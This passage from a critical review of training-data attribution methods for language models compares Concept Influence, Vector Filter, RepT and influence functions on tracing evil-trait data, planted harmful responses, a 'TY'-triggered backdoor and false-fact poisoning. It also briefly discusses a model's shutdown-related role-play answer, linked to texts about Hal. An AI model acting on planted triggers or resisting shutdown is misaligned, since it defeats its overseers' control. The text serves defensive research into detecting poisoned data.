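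Removing high-scoring examples substantially lowered the trait ratings, and Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on every dataset. In the reverse test for insecure code, training on the full dataset produced an evil rating of about 1, while training on a small, highly ranked part of it produced a rating roughly ten times higher. The scores that need little compute did well when the training data resembled the test questions, but Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematical mistakes.

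| Method | Seconds to score 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Vector Filter | 57 |
| Projection Difference | 142 |
| Influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |

These times exclude preparing the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is wider. Kowal and colleagues derive the faster scores as approximations to Concept Influence, but the derivation replaces two large matrices with the identity and treats a gradient as proportional to a difference between hidden states. Vector Filter is easier to interpret as a measure of how strongly a text expresses the trait than as an estimate of what training on that text would do.

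Even so, Vector Filter did best on OpenAssistant, a real collection of human-written conversations. Training on all the English conversations raised a base model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil rating of 0.8. Some of the difference in evil ratings may come from training on less data, since the rating rose with the amount of data. The evil ratings are also all close to the bottom of a 100-point scale. This is still a good result for a developer who wants a safer dataset, but it doesn't establish which examples made the original model worse.

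### Tracing planted behaviour through hidden states

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, also use hidden states, but they start from a particular bad answer. Their method, RepT, describes each example by two lists of numbers joined together:

1. the hidden state of the last token in the prompt, which summarises the request
2. the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state at the first token of the response, which indicates how that state would have to change to make the response more likely.

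The score is the cosine similarity between the training example's list and the bad answer's list. RepT uses the layer whose hidden states differ most from those of the layer before it, or the last layer if no single layer stands out.

The researchers planted bad examples in ordinary instruction data, so they knew which ones to look for. Some planted examples gave harmful responses. Others contained a backdoor that changed the tone of the response whenever the prompt began with "TY". A third kind taught false facts by replacing Ag (the symbol for silver) with Na, or Canada with Korea. The table gives the share of planted examples among the 100 highest-ranked for Llama-2-7B.

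| Planted behaviour | RepT | Best of six baselines | Influence function | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 0.996 | 0.425 (LESS) | 0.056 | 0.05 |
| Backdoor | 0.999 | 0.085 (LESS) | 0.053 | 0.05 |
| Ag → Na | 0.939 | 0.391 (LoGra) | 0.347 | 0.10 |
| Canada → Korea | 0.920 | 0.338 (TracIn) | 0.276 | 0.10 |

RepT's lead is very large, but all six baselines (influence functions, DataInf, TracIn, RapidIn, LESS and LoGra) use parameter gradients. BM25 would have been a useful addition, because a text search for "TY" would probably find the backdoor examples too. The planted examples also resemble one another and the bad answers, so a method can find them by recognising the type of text. Finding them this way is useful for cleaning data, but the experiment doesn't test whether RepT can identify which of two harmful examples had more effect.

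The main experiments with RepT compare models trained with and without planted data. The rate of harmful responses from Llama-2-7B was 100% with the planted data and 0.53% without it, so the planted examples as a group caused the behaviour. The main experiments don't remove the examples that RepT found and retrain the model. Removing nearly all of the planted examples would probably prevent most of the behaviour, although a few harmful examples can be enough to weaken a model's safety training.

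On Llama-2-7B with LoRA, RepT took 0.37 hours, compared with 0.56 for LESS and 20.11 for influence functions. With all parameters fine-tuned, RepT took 0.43 hours and LESS took 140. On the 70-billion-parameter model, LESS was slightly faster than RepT (4.76 hours against 4.97) and used half the memory, although Li and colleagues describe RepT as the fastest method with the lowest memory use throughout. RepT was far more accurate on that model, where planted examples made up 98.5% of its top 100, against 38% for LESS.

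### Reading the list

In a case study, a person judges what the top-ranked texts have in common, usually from a list that has already been filtered. The Anthropic researchers set aside texts whose influence came from only a few tokens because these often looked irrelevant, though they didn't know whether such texts reflected real influence or errors in the method. For the clips question, they skipped five texts that just repeated tokens such as "add" before choosing the smallest model's example. For the binary search program, they showed the largest model's third-ranked text because it was more interesting than the first two. They disclosed these choices and published crowdworkers' summaries of the full lists for several queries, but a reader who sees only the chosen examples will get too favourable an impression of the method.

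Highlighting the influential words in a text can also mislead. If a training text is influential because the model learned to predict "George" in "President George Washington", the highlight falls on "President", the token before it. Attention layers can gather information from a whole sentence into a punctuation mark, which may then be highlighted even though deleting it would change little. The Anthropic researchers found the highlighting useful for locating the relevant part of a text, but learned little from whether a particular word had a positive or negative score.

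Kowal and colleagues warn that people reading the highest-scoring training examples may disagree, miss patterns or find what they expect. They group the training data using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into features, many of which have a recognisable theme. For an answer recommending violent revenge, influence functions gave high scores to features for legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence gave high scores to features for slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. The second set fits the evil trait better, but Concept Influence was given a direction for that trait, so a good fit is partly to be expected. They also report that Concept Influence's top feature scored nearly 2,000 times higher than the top feature from influence functions. That ratio means little, because Concept Influence measures changes in a trait's activation and influence functions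 measure changes in loss.

Readers' judgements about what the top-ranked texts have in common would be more reliable if those texts were mixed with random texts on the same subject and readers weren't told which were which. If readers can't pick out the top-ranked texts, they probably made up their explanation to fit the ranking.

OLMoTrace (2025) is a public tool that shows training text matching a model's output. A match can help someone check where a phrase or fact appears in the training data, which doesn't require an influence score. The match is not meant to show that the text caused the output.

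### Turning a persuasive case into a test

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* suggests that role-playing like the shutdown answer comes from imitation rather than sophisticated planning. The texts about Hal make imitation plausible because they contain a machine that wants to keep running. But a score only estimates which texts made the answer more probable, so it can't show what computation produced the answer. The scores also came from smaller pretrained models, while the answer came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant. They help explain why the smaller models would give the answer some probability, but not why the assistant gave it.

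Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blame approximation errors, uncertain convergence during fine-tuning, and the fact that a change in parameters needn't produce a matching change in behaviour. A sensible-looking list of influential training examples doesn't rule out these problems, since a search for texts on the same subject would often produce one too.

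Researchers can make their attribution results more credible without retraining the model by testing their method on outputs they can already explain. The Anthropic researchers did this with famous quotations, and their method ranked the source passages highest. This strengthens their finding of no clear copying in the assistant's ordinary answers, though they could have missed subtler copying or a source outside their sample of the training data.

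Researchers can also write new texts to test a pattern. Anthropic researchers noticed that the texts influencing "The first President of the United States was George Washington" consistently mentioned the office before the name. They wrote artificial training texts and found that the influence fell almost to zero when they reversed the order of the key phrases. This is good evidence about what the influence scores respond to, but weaker evidence about what a model would learn from the new texts, because the researchers didn't train a model on them.

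Retraining tests the causal claim more directly. Ruis and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples, then repeated the fine-tuning without 2,000 of them. Average accuracy over five runs was 0.57 after removing random examples, 0.43 after removing those ranked highest by TracIn, and 0.38 after removing those ranked highest by influence functions. On a multiple-choice task with 10,000 examples, removing 2,500 gave accuracies of 0.81, 0.79 and 0.74, in the same order. These results support using the scores to find examples that matter for accuracy, but they come from fine-tuning a different Cohere model, so they don't confirm that documents about slopes taught the Command R models to calculate slopes.

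Researchers could test that claim directly by training two smaller models from scratch, one without the documents that explain slopes and one without an equal number of other mathematical documents. If the first model did worse at slopes than the second across several random seeds, the slope documents would have a causal role in models of that size. If both models did equally well, the slope documents might still have helped the original model, since other documents could have made up for their removal.
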